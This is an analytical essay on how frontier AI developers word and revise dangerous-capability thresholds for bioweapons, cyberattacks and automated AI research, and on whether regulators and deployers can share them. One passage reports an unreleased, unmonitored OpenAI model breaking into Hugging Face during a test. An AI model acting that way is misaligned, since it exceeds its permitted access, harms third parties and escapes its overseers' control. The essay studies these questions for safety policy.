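# Do dangerous-capability thresholds keep their meaning when developers, regulators and deployers share them?

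## What a capability threshold is, and what it means for one to be stable

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer promises to put specified safeguards in place. These may be tighter security around the model, filters on its answers or checks on who can use it. If they are not enough, the developer may have to hold the model back. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the gravest risks of their most capable models. Most of the thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do research with little human control. A verdict is a decision about whether a given model has crossed a threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the company's "Critical"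 threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Government institutes now check such verdicts, legislators write duties around similar categories, and firms that build products on the models use the verdicts as a guide to risk. But the categories began as each company's own tool. Anthropic loosely modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, on the numbered biosafety levels that set containment requirements for laboratories working with dangerous germs. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework the same year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of large developers, traces this type of framework to these two documents and a primer by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

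Governments then asked for more thresholds. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company was to publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the commitments let a company define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which the model is used. But in a comment printed with the announcement, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds "need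 to be interoperable".

### One threshold and the people who use it

Most large developers have some version of the same threshold for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) summarizes it as whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available.

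The developer writes that sentence for models that do not exist yet, and so uses somewhat flexible wording. The team that tests a finished model has to replace "significantly" with scores on particular tasks, and there is no settled method for doing so. The Forum advises combining several kinds of evidence, but acknowledges that it remains unclear which combination shows that a model has crossed the threshold. A regulator who cites the threshold needs it to mark the point at which a duty begins, preferably the same point for every company. The deployer, a firm that puts the model into its own product, may see only a line in the system card, the document in which the developer reports its tests and verdicts. From that line, the deployer has to decide whether to vet its customers, keep logs, or choose another model.

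All four are using one sentence, and the sentence has at least five moving parts.

The meaning of a capability threshold depends partly on who receives the help. A "novice" might be a science graduate who has never grown a virus, or someone who left school at sixteen. In the version of its threshold current in May 2025, Anthropic assumed a novice with a basic science background, funding and up to a year to work. Without the money and the year, the same novice would be much less worrying and would need much more help from a model.

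The choice between "or" and "and" can change the task a threshold describes. If the wording is "obtain, produce or deploy", a model that helps with any one of these crosses the threshold. Amazon's wording in the same period required that a non-expert be able to produce *and* deploy a weapon, and do so reliably. A model that is excellent at explaining where to buy equipment but poor at rescuing a failed culture could cross the first threshold without crossing Amazon's.

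A change in the baseline, meaning what the tester compares the model with, is probably the least visible way to alter a threshold and the most damaging. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a certain pathogen takes twenty steps. A novice can complete five with the internet of 2021, nine with today's search engines and older chatbots, and eleven with the new model. Suppose also that uplift, the gain in what a person can achieve with the model, counts as "significant" at four extra steps. The new model crosses that threshold if the baseline is 2021, because the uplift is six steps, but not if the baseline is today, because the uplift is only two. If three more models follow, each two steps better than what was available before, the novice reaches step seventeen, yet a developer that updates its baseline each time never has to report a crossing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk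 creep". It also gives the case against freezing the baseline, which is that a developer using a past year's baseline may keep heavy safeguards while a competitor offers the same abilities without them.

Then there is the amount of help. Developers write "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum's biosafety brief admits that each of them must still use its own judgement about what the adjective requires. A number would not settle the matter by itself. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply together the chances of getting through each:

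P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

The chance of success at each stage is conditional on success at the earlier stages. As an invented example, suppose a model raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 0.2 to 0.8, while the combined chance for the other five stages stays at 0.01. The overall chance rises from 0.002 to 0.008. Assessors could correctly describe this as either a fourfold increase or six extra successes per thousand attempts.

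The final part of a threshold is the harm. Anthropic's biological threshold in 2026 refers to "catastrophic damages", but there is no agreed size for a catastrophe. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

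Developers have left much of this undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published policies and gives every company less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. It also notes that the thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

AI law contains two other kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation regulators, for example, say failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a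 probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler and colleagues compare compute, capability and risk thresholds, and show that the more closely a threshold tracks actual harm, the harder it is to measure. Compute is easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that a compute threshold can miss a small model with harmful abilities and burden evaluators with large, harmless ones. Risk is the main concern, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI, which has no equivalent of aviation's records of component failure. Capability falls between the two, because testers can observe what a model does, but how much harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

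For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state the risk they will accept, model which abilities would push risk above that level, set capability thresholds there, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for day-to-day decisions. Most developers use capability thresholds to make decisions but have not stated the risk they will accept. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers consider whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, but seldom how likely that is. A threshold without a stated level of risk behind it is hard for anyone outside the company to interpret, because they have nothing to refer to when its wording doesn't settle a case.

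### Clarity, consistency and actionability

When people other than its author use a threshold, it can fail in ways that need different repairs. A threshold is clear if different parties take its words to mean the same thing, consistent if they reach the same verdict on the same model, and actionable if a party who receives a verdict knows from it what to do and can do it. Each of these can fail while the other two hold, as some invented cases show.

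Suppose a developer reads "novice" as a biology graduate without laboratory experience, while a government institute reads it as anybody without a degree, and they have never compared definitions. If a model is capable enough to help both kinds of novice enormously, both bodies announce that it has crossed the threshold, and the deployer carries out the measures it is given. The threshold lacks clarity, but nobody will notice until a less capable model helps only one kind of novice enough to cross it and the two bodies reach different conclusions.

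Or suppose the two bodies have agreed on written definitions. A novice has no biology beyond school, the baseline is web search without AI, and "significant" means twice the success rate on a named laboratory task. The developer tests the model with twenty volunteers for an afternoon and finds that the success rate does not double. The institute tests it with a hundred volunteers for a month, using a better harness (the software and instructions wrapped around a model in a test), and finds that it does. A deployer would know how to act on either result. Here consistency has failed, and a more careful definition would not have prevented this, because the disagreement is over how to test.

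A threshold can fail to be actionable even when everyone agrees on what it means and that a model has crossed it. Suppose a small company has downloaded such a model and built it into a tutoring program for chemistry students. The threshold's safeguards are protecting the model's files against theft and monitoring all its users worldwide. The company understands both requirements but can meet neither, because other people have copies of the same files.

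Agreement on a threshold's wording is weak evidence that the threshold is stable. Reports on safety frameworks tend to concentrate on how clear the wording is, because anyone can read a policy. Anterola and colleagues find that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have converged on roughly the same meaning for their lower biological threshold, but they give this little weight. One reason is that Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes Anthropic's version of the threshold.

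### Agreement on a worthless category

Researchers who study measurement distinguish reliability from validity. A category is reliable if assessors who apply it independently agree, and valid if it tracks what it is meant to track, which for a capability threshold is danger. Consistency, as defined above, is a form of reliability and does not guarantee validity. For example, assessors would agree perfectly on a rule that classed models as dangerous when their names had an even number of letters, but the rule would not identify dangerous models. Compute thresholds have a milder version of this problem. Assessors can come close to agreement on them, though *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes some confusion even over how to count the operations. But better data and more efficient training let developers reach the same abilities with less compute,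 so the agreed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger over time.

A capability threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose every assessor uses the same written virology exam to decide whether a model "significantly helps". Their verdicts will agree closely, but if amateurs are held back by poor laboratory skills or the lack of a laboratory, the exam doesn't measure the danger and the agreement isn't reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief concedes that help with information may not be enough to get anyone past the practical obstacles, so it would use the threshold mainly to prompt further assessment and safeguards.

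Agreement still matters, because the amount of disagreement sets a minimum for the amount of error. Assume that every model either is or is not dangerous in the relevant sense. Whenever two assessors give opposite verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 models out of 100, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, and their error rates average at least 15 per cent. Complete agreement sets no maximum, since both could be wrong about all 100 models. Raw agreement can also make assessments look more reliable than they are. When almost no model crosses the threshold, two assessors who almost always answer "not crossed" will rarely differ, and statisticians correct for this. A study of agreement can therefore show that a threshold has a problem, but showing that it is sound requires evidence about what people actually manage to do with the models.

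### Differences that are not faults

Some disagreement is deliberate. Suppose two agencies study the same test results and both estimate a 20 per cent chance that a model gives novices significant help. One agency acts whenever the chance exceeds 10 per cent, and the other acts only when it exceeds 50 per cent. The stricter agency issues a precautionary verdict, treating the model as over the threshold because it could not rule that out. The agencies agree about the biology and the model but differ about how much caution they owe the public, which is a political choice each is entitled to make.

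Anyone who relies on the agencies' verdicts needs to see why they differ. If both agencies publish the estimate and the cut-off, a deployer in a third country can reinterpret either verdict using its own cut-off. If they publish only "crossed" and "not crossed", the deployer cannot tell whether they disagree about policy or about the facts. Instability here means a difference that the parties did not choose or that outsiders cannot see.

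The same goes for differences over time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023. A rewrite at that point may be prudent, since the company knows far more than it did, but it may also be convenient for the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from a weakened commitment.

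A case from April 2026, described by Anterola and colleagues, is harder to classify. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two runs out of ten, and OpenAI classed it as "High" in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six runs out of ten, but this crossed no threshold in Anthropic's framework because Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its list two months earlier. Although Anthropic had made that change publicly, a customer who assumed that the model that crossed no threshold was less capable would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. For such cases, Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, a minimum threshold and test procedure for all developers. Each developer could be stricter than the floor but not laxer.

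### The case for leaving a category loose

A respectable argument from the sociology of science holds that all this asks too much. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the work of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, from 1907 to 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about how environments limit the range of species. He depended on amateur naturalists who liked camping and collecting, trappers who wanted money, a wealthy patron who wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and a university with its own ambitions. The museum flourished even though they never agreed on what the specimens were for. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

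Part of their explanation is the boundary object, a thing or idea "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough for each group to recognise it as the same. It is loosely structured when groups share it, and each group gives it a tighter structure for its own work. They found several types, including collections everyone could borrow from (such as the museum itself), deliberately vague ideals (such as the concept of a species), and standard forms for collectors to fill in. The most useful type here is what they call coincident boundaries. The amateurs' maps of California showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline.

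A threshold could work in this way, as an engineering milestone for the developer, a legal trigger for the regulator and a note in a purchasing file for the deployer. The categories have spread partly because they are loose. Insisting that all three parties read a threshold identically would take years of negotiation, and sixteen companies probably would not have signed anything in Seoul on those terms.

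The museum's success, however, is better evidence that parties can have different purposes than that they can use loose tests. The other reason Star and Griesemer give for that success is standard methods. Grinnell required every collector to record the place, time and habitat in a set format, regardless of why they collected or what they believed about evolution. The outline of California was also the same for everyone who used the map. By this analogy, the parties to a threshold can differ widely in how they interpret a category and why they care about it, so long as they agree on which models fall inside it and how to find out. The category can then be somewhat less clear, but it must still be applied consistently. Star herself later observed, in a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, that administrators and regulators tend over time to try to standardise such shared objects anyway.

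The analogy is weakest on motive. A collector in Grinnell's system gained by keeping accurate notes because, in a line Star and Griesemer quote, "the better the records the more valuable the specimens". A developer that finds its own model over a threshold may have to delay a release or restrict its customers, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to argue, after the event, that the risk was acceptable. Loose wording is harmless when everyone involved benefits from an accurate record, but a developer that stands to lose from one can use loose wording to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

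## The wording of thresholds, compared across companies and over time

Developers publish their policies, so outsiders can see how loosely thresholds are worded. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve policies that were public in December 2025 and records which of nine elements each contains. Nine policies set capability thresholds, while those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that, testers may underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do.

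Such a count shows that a policy has a threshold, but not that any two thresholds are alike. METR includes xAI among the nine, yet xAI's criterion for biology and chemistry was that its model should answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions. This measures how reliably the model refuses, so a model with expert knowledge would stay within the limit if it refused, while one with little knowledge would exceed it by trying to answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave low marks for defining tolerable risk even to companies whose policies contain all nine elements.

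Companies also use the same level name for different capabilities. OpenAI calls a model "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological threat. Microsoft calls a model "High" if it helps someone educated in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. A model that could guide a school-leaver through a known attack would be Critical at Microsoft and might be only High at OpenAI.

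### Biological and chemical weapons

The table below splits the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into parts. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The other two companies' wording comes from METR's collection, which has OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and DeepMind's of September 2025. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

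| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Compared with | How much help or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | to "create/obtain and deploy" non-novel weapons | not stated | "significantly help"; "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI High | "novice" actors with "a basic relevant technical background" | to "create known biological or chemical threats" | "tools available in 2021" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
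| DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "reference scenarios" | a world "without generative AI" | "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "a well-resourced team" | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" of novel weapons | "the best AI models as of 2023" | the model can "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist; harm like that of COVID-19 or worse |
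| OpenAI Critical | "an expert", or nobody | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or making a regulated or novel agent "without human intervention" | not stated | "enable" |

The three lower thresholds come closest to matching one another. All of them concern people with modest training or means, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have existing kinds of weapon in mind. Anterola and colleagues consider this level the most promising place in biology to set a shared minimum.

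Even here, the companies describe different people. Anthropic's example would include a physics graduate, whereas OpenAI requires a relevant background. DeepMind describes resources and leaves out education, so its wording covers a virologist with a doctorate and no money, who is not a novice. Anterola and colleagues plausibly infer that DeepMind means a similar level of expertise, but DeepMind doesn't state this. The tasks also differ, because OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's includes deploying it. A model that helped a novice grow a pathogen but not release it would therefore be over OpenAI's threshold and arguably under Anthropic's.

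OpenAI compares its models with "tools available in 2021", and DeepMind compares its models with what people can do "without generative AI". These baselines were nearly equivalent at first, because hardly anyone had a competent chatbot in 2021. But OpenAI's holds every tool at its 2021 level, while DeepMind's leaves out only generative AI. If someone publishes a clearer laboratory protocol in 2026, or a manufacturer starts selling a cheaper machine for making DNA, a novice without AI can get further than before. That raises DeepMind's baseline, leaving the model less to add, but doesn't change OpenAI's, so the gap between the two will grow a little every year. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which leaves room for risk creep if those tools include rival chatbots.

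The three companies agree less at the upper level. DeepMind has no second threshold for these weapons. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that runs laboratory equipment and makes a dangerous agent, even a known one, with no human involved. Anthropic's CB-2 would not cover a known agent, because it concerns only novel weapons. Of the three, only Anthropic gives its upper threshold a baseline and a scale of harm.

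### Cyberattacks and automated AI research

| Threshold | What has to be true | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: OpenAI High | the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | not stated |
| Cyber: OpenAI Critical | it finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | not stated |
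| Cyber: DeepMind uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | "without generative AI" |
| Cyber: Anthropic | no threshold | – |
| AI research: Anthropic | models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", or progress runs at "double the rate", plausibly because of AI | the expected pace, and the fastest sustained pace without much AI help |
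| AI research: OpenAI High | the effect equals giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | researchers in 2024 |
| AI research: OpenAI Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | progress in 2024 |
| AI research: DeepMind acceleration level 1 | AI progress is "substantially accelerating" | "historical rates" |
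| AI research: DeepMind automation level 1 | the model can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI | the cost of the human team |

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are based on what a model can do, while DeepMind's is based on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model can therefore meet OpenAI's High level without meeting DeepMind's. For example, a model that can break into well-defended company networks unaided is High by OpenAI's wording, regardless of how much harm follows. But if the companies' own security staff first use it to find and close the gaps, the expected damage may not grow, in which case the model stays below DeepMind's level. DeepMind's threshold is closer to what people fear but, like any threshold based on risk, harder for a tester to apply.

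Magic, a smaller developer, is more specific than any of the three. One of its examples is a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars' worth of computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. No one will test this on a real power grid, but two assessors who read the sentence would at least imagine the same person with the same budget.

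For automated AI research, all three large companies use the speed of progress as a sign, but they have chosen different speeds. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Tripling the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed criterion. Because progress compounds, the gap is wider than the difference between two and five suggests. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing and algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), while five times the pace gives a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

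Small differences in wording also change what meets each threshold. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company can "observe or expect", so a forecast is enough. DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", which nobody can establish until it has happened. OpenAI's High level is about how much assistance researchers get. Anthropic explicitly distinguishes this from the pace of progress, because doubling the work put into research does not necessarily double the results.

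Each company also measures its models against its own staff, so a model that could replace one company's researchers might not be able to replace another's. An outside assessor would have to know how good each company's researchers are.

This makes part of Anthropic's own policy hard to apply. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety posture if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It defines "highly capable" by its own AI research threshold. To know whether the promise applies, Anthropic has to judge whether a rival's model could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of progress, using whatever the rival has published about a differently worded threshold.

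### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic publishes a changelog, so outsiders can follow its thresholds from version to version. It has released nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change affecting thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with tests specified in advance |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Turns the threshold for models that can replicate on their own into a checkpoint for further testing; adds one for AI research; replaces the specified tests with a general case that the model is far enough below each threshold |
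| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No new thresholds; removes some insiders from the list of thieves that security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Full rewrite; drops cyberattacks |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Specifies that AI must double the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | No change to thresholds; gives Anthropic's oversight trust more power over external review |
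| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewords CB-2 |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Specifies that a constant or slowing pace does not cross the AI research threshold, however much AI contributes to it |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed what follows when a model reaches a threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), each threshold came with "Required Safeguards", and if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Version 3.4 lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and what the whole industry ought to do in another, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A reader who compared only the descriptions of dangerous abilities would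 miss this change.

Cyberattacks never had a full threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed them as a capability that might need stronger safeguards and said it would work out the level in a later version. It explained that by the time models reached that level, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic continued to test for cyber abilities, but no result would oblige it to act. None of the four later changelog entries mentions a cyber threshold.

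The lower weapons threshold narrowed. In version 2.2 it covered help with any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. By version 3.2 it covered only chemical and biological weapons, and only those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The older wording would have covered help with a crude poison that could kill a dozen people, but the newer wording probably does not.

A similar change removed the lower of the two AI research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later. The current policy doesn't mention an entry-level researcher and instead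 requires that the model be able to replace the entire research staff. Anthropic did add a separate category for AI systems that could plausibly sabotage important work, which addresses much of the danger the old threshold was meant to flag. But anyone tracking whether Anthropic's models can replace a junior researcher no longer gets an answer.

### Is the new CB-2 a clarification?

The best-documented revision concerns CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. In April 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and use weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published that month, Anthropic wrote that under this wording, taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons.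 It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because such a "very literal reading" did not match the risks the policy was about. Anterola and colleagues, who quote these passages, add that Anthropic said it would probably revise the language.

It did so on 26 May. Since then, a model has met the threshold only if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would "otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Footnotes in version 3.4 add that "a small number" might mean hundreds, that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and that the harm should be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

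*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces Anthropic's description of the change from its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and believed that past system cards' arguments for why a model was below the old threshold would also work for the new one. Anthropic has used stronger words elsewhere. Its updates page says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change under the heading "Updated threshold".

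To test the claim, suppose a team is working on a novel pathogen that could be far worse than COVID-19. A model reads the literature, plans experiments and works out why a culture has failed, which cuts the team's work from four years to two. The team still needs a leading specialist for the hardest step, and has hired one. This model has crossed CB-2 under the April wording, because most people would consider halving the time significant help, but not under the May wording, because it does not replace the specialist.

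If the model did replace the specialist, but only for weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, it would fall below the April threshold, which required damage far beyond that, and above the current one. Anthropic therefore changed the threshold, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The current wording requires more help from the model but less harm from the weapon, so each wording covers some models that the other does not.

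However, Anthropic made a narrower claim than "nothing has changed", about the arguments in its past system cards. An argument that a model could not do what the top specialists do would carry over to the new wording, but an argument that the resulting weapon would be no worse than COVID-19 would not. The Opus 4.7 card suggests that Anthropic was judging models by something like the new wording while the old wording was still in force, and in that sense the May text did clarify the company's practice. But this also means that anyone outside Anthropic who had applied the published wording to Opus 4.7 in April would have reached the opposite verdict from Anthropic's, and by Anthropic's own account would have read the wording correctly.

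In the same system card, Anthropic admitted that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It has not reworded the threshold since. It may see little need to, because it already applies the corresponding safeguards to its strongest models as a precaution and loses nothing if the threshold stays vague. A regulator or smaller developer that wanted to adopt CB-1 would have more use for precise wording.

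### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The second version dates from April 2025, and the company announced its current rewrite on 18 August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events. Astra was close to the Critical level for cybersecurity, and during a test an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Better wording would not have helped in that case, since safeguards that depend on a model's ability come too late if the developer underestimates that ability.

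OpenAI immediately announced one new rule, which requires close monitoring whenever the company uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The monitoring increases computing by about 20 per cent. OpenAI can apply this kind of threshold quickly, but it is nearly useless to anyone who cannot compare a new model with Sol.

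OpenAI's new framework does not appear to have come out by mid-November 2026, and the company placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September under the existing one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to the public. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its earlier policies listed specific controls, but it now asks for "a strong argument" that risk is low. It also concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

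Paraphrasing a threshold can also change its meaning. At the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, a model develops exploits "of all severity levels" in "hardened real-world critical systems" and does so "without human intervention". OpenAI's announcement about Astra described the level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This version omits the severity levels, doesn't require the systems to be critical, and apparently allows a person to guide some of the steps. OpenAI may just have been simplifying the wording for a general audience. If its assessors understood the threshold this way, they used a test that is easier for a model to meet than the written one, which in this case made the company more cautious.

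OpenAI has asked other leading developers to agree on common thresholds and to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, as the closest available approximation to a model's "IQ", with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers could probably agree on a perplexity score much more easily than on what counts as "significant help". But the score would not distinguish a model that is good at virology from one that is good at poetry, which is also a weakness of compute thresholds.

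### Learning, or moving the line

The case for revising thresholds is that companies wrote them before anyone had seen the models. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 by saying that two years had taught it "a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. For example, its first policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" had two meanings, and version 3.1 removed one of them. The old CB-2 had a worse defect. If many models already cross a threshold on a plain reading, it can no longer be used to identify the dangerous ones, and keeping the wording for consistency would have preserved that defect.

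The case against is mostly about timing. Anthropic replaced the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out a crossing. It reworded CB-2 a month or so after conceding that models crossed it on a literal reading. The July change to the AI research threshold settled a case in which AI offsets a slowdown elsewhere. If progress has been running at ten units a year and would fall to four without AI, but AI keeps it at ten, then AI has more than doubled what the pace would have been. Anthropic specified that this does not count. That reading is reasonable, because a steady trend is not the runaway process that the threshold is meant to catch. But in each of these cases Anthropic resolved the doubt in a way that left its models below the threshold.

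Competition makes this more worrying. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt weaker ones while claiming commitments similar to everyone else's, which puts pressure on its rivals to match it. This can happen without bad faith if each company resolves its own doubtful cases in its own favour and notices that the others do the same.

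Two facts count against the cynical view that companies reword thresholds only to avoid crossing them. First, Anthropic loosened the harm clause of CB-2, which makes some models easier to place over the threshold. A company that only wanted to avoid crossings would have had no reason to do that. Second, both OpenAI and Anthropic have since declared crossings. OpenAI put Astra at the Critical level while a rewrite was already under way, when it could have waited for the new text. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, four months after narrowing it.

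The evidence is consistent with a mixture of motives, and better evidence would be easy to produce. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for several of its revisions, though it lists none for the full rewrite of version 3.0. These comparisons show which words changed, but not whether any verdict changed as a result. Whenever a developer revised a threshold, it could judge its current models under both the old and the new wording and publish both results. Outsiders could then see whether the revision had moved a model across the line. For CB-2, Anthropic would have reported that Opus 4.7 was over the old threshold as written and under the new one, which is more informative than the word "clarification".

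### One text, two readings

Even a complete set of marked-up policies would not show how people apply the words. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and much other unpublished data so that it could review the part on automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But they thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

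At about that time, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company changed this on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold. The company explained that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows for both observation and expectation, but it does not specify how confident an expectation must be to count.

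## Verdicts on real models, by developers and by outside assessors

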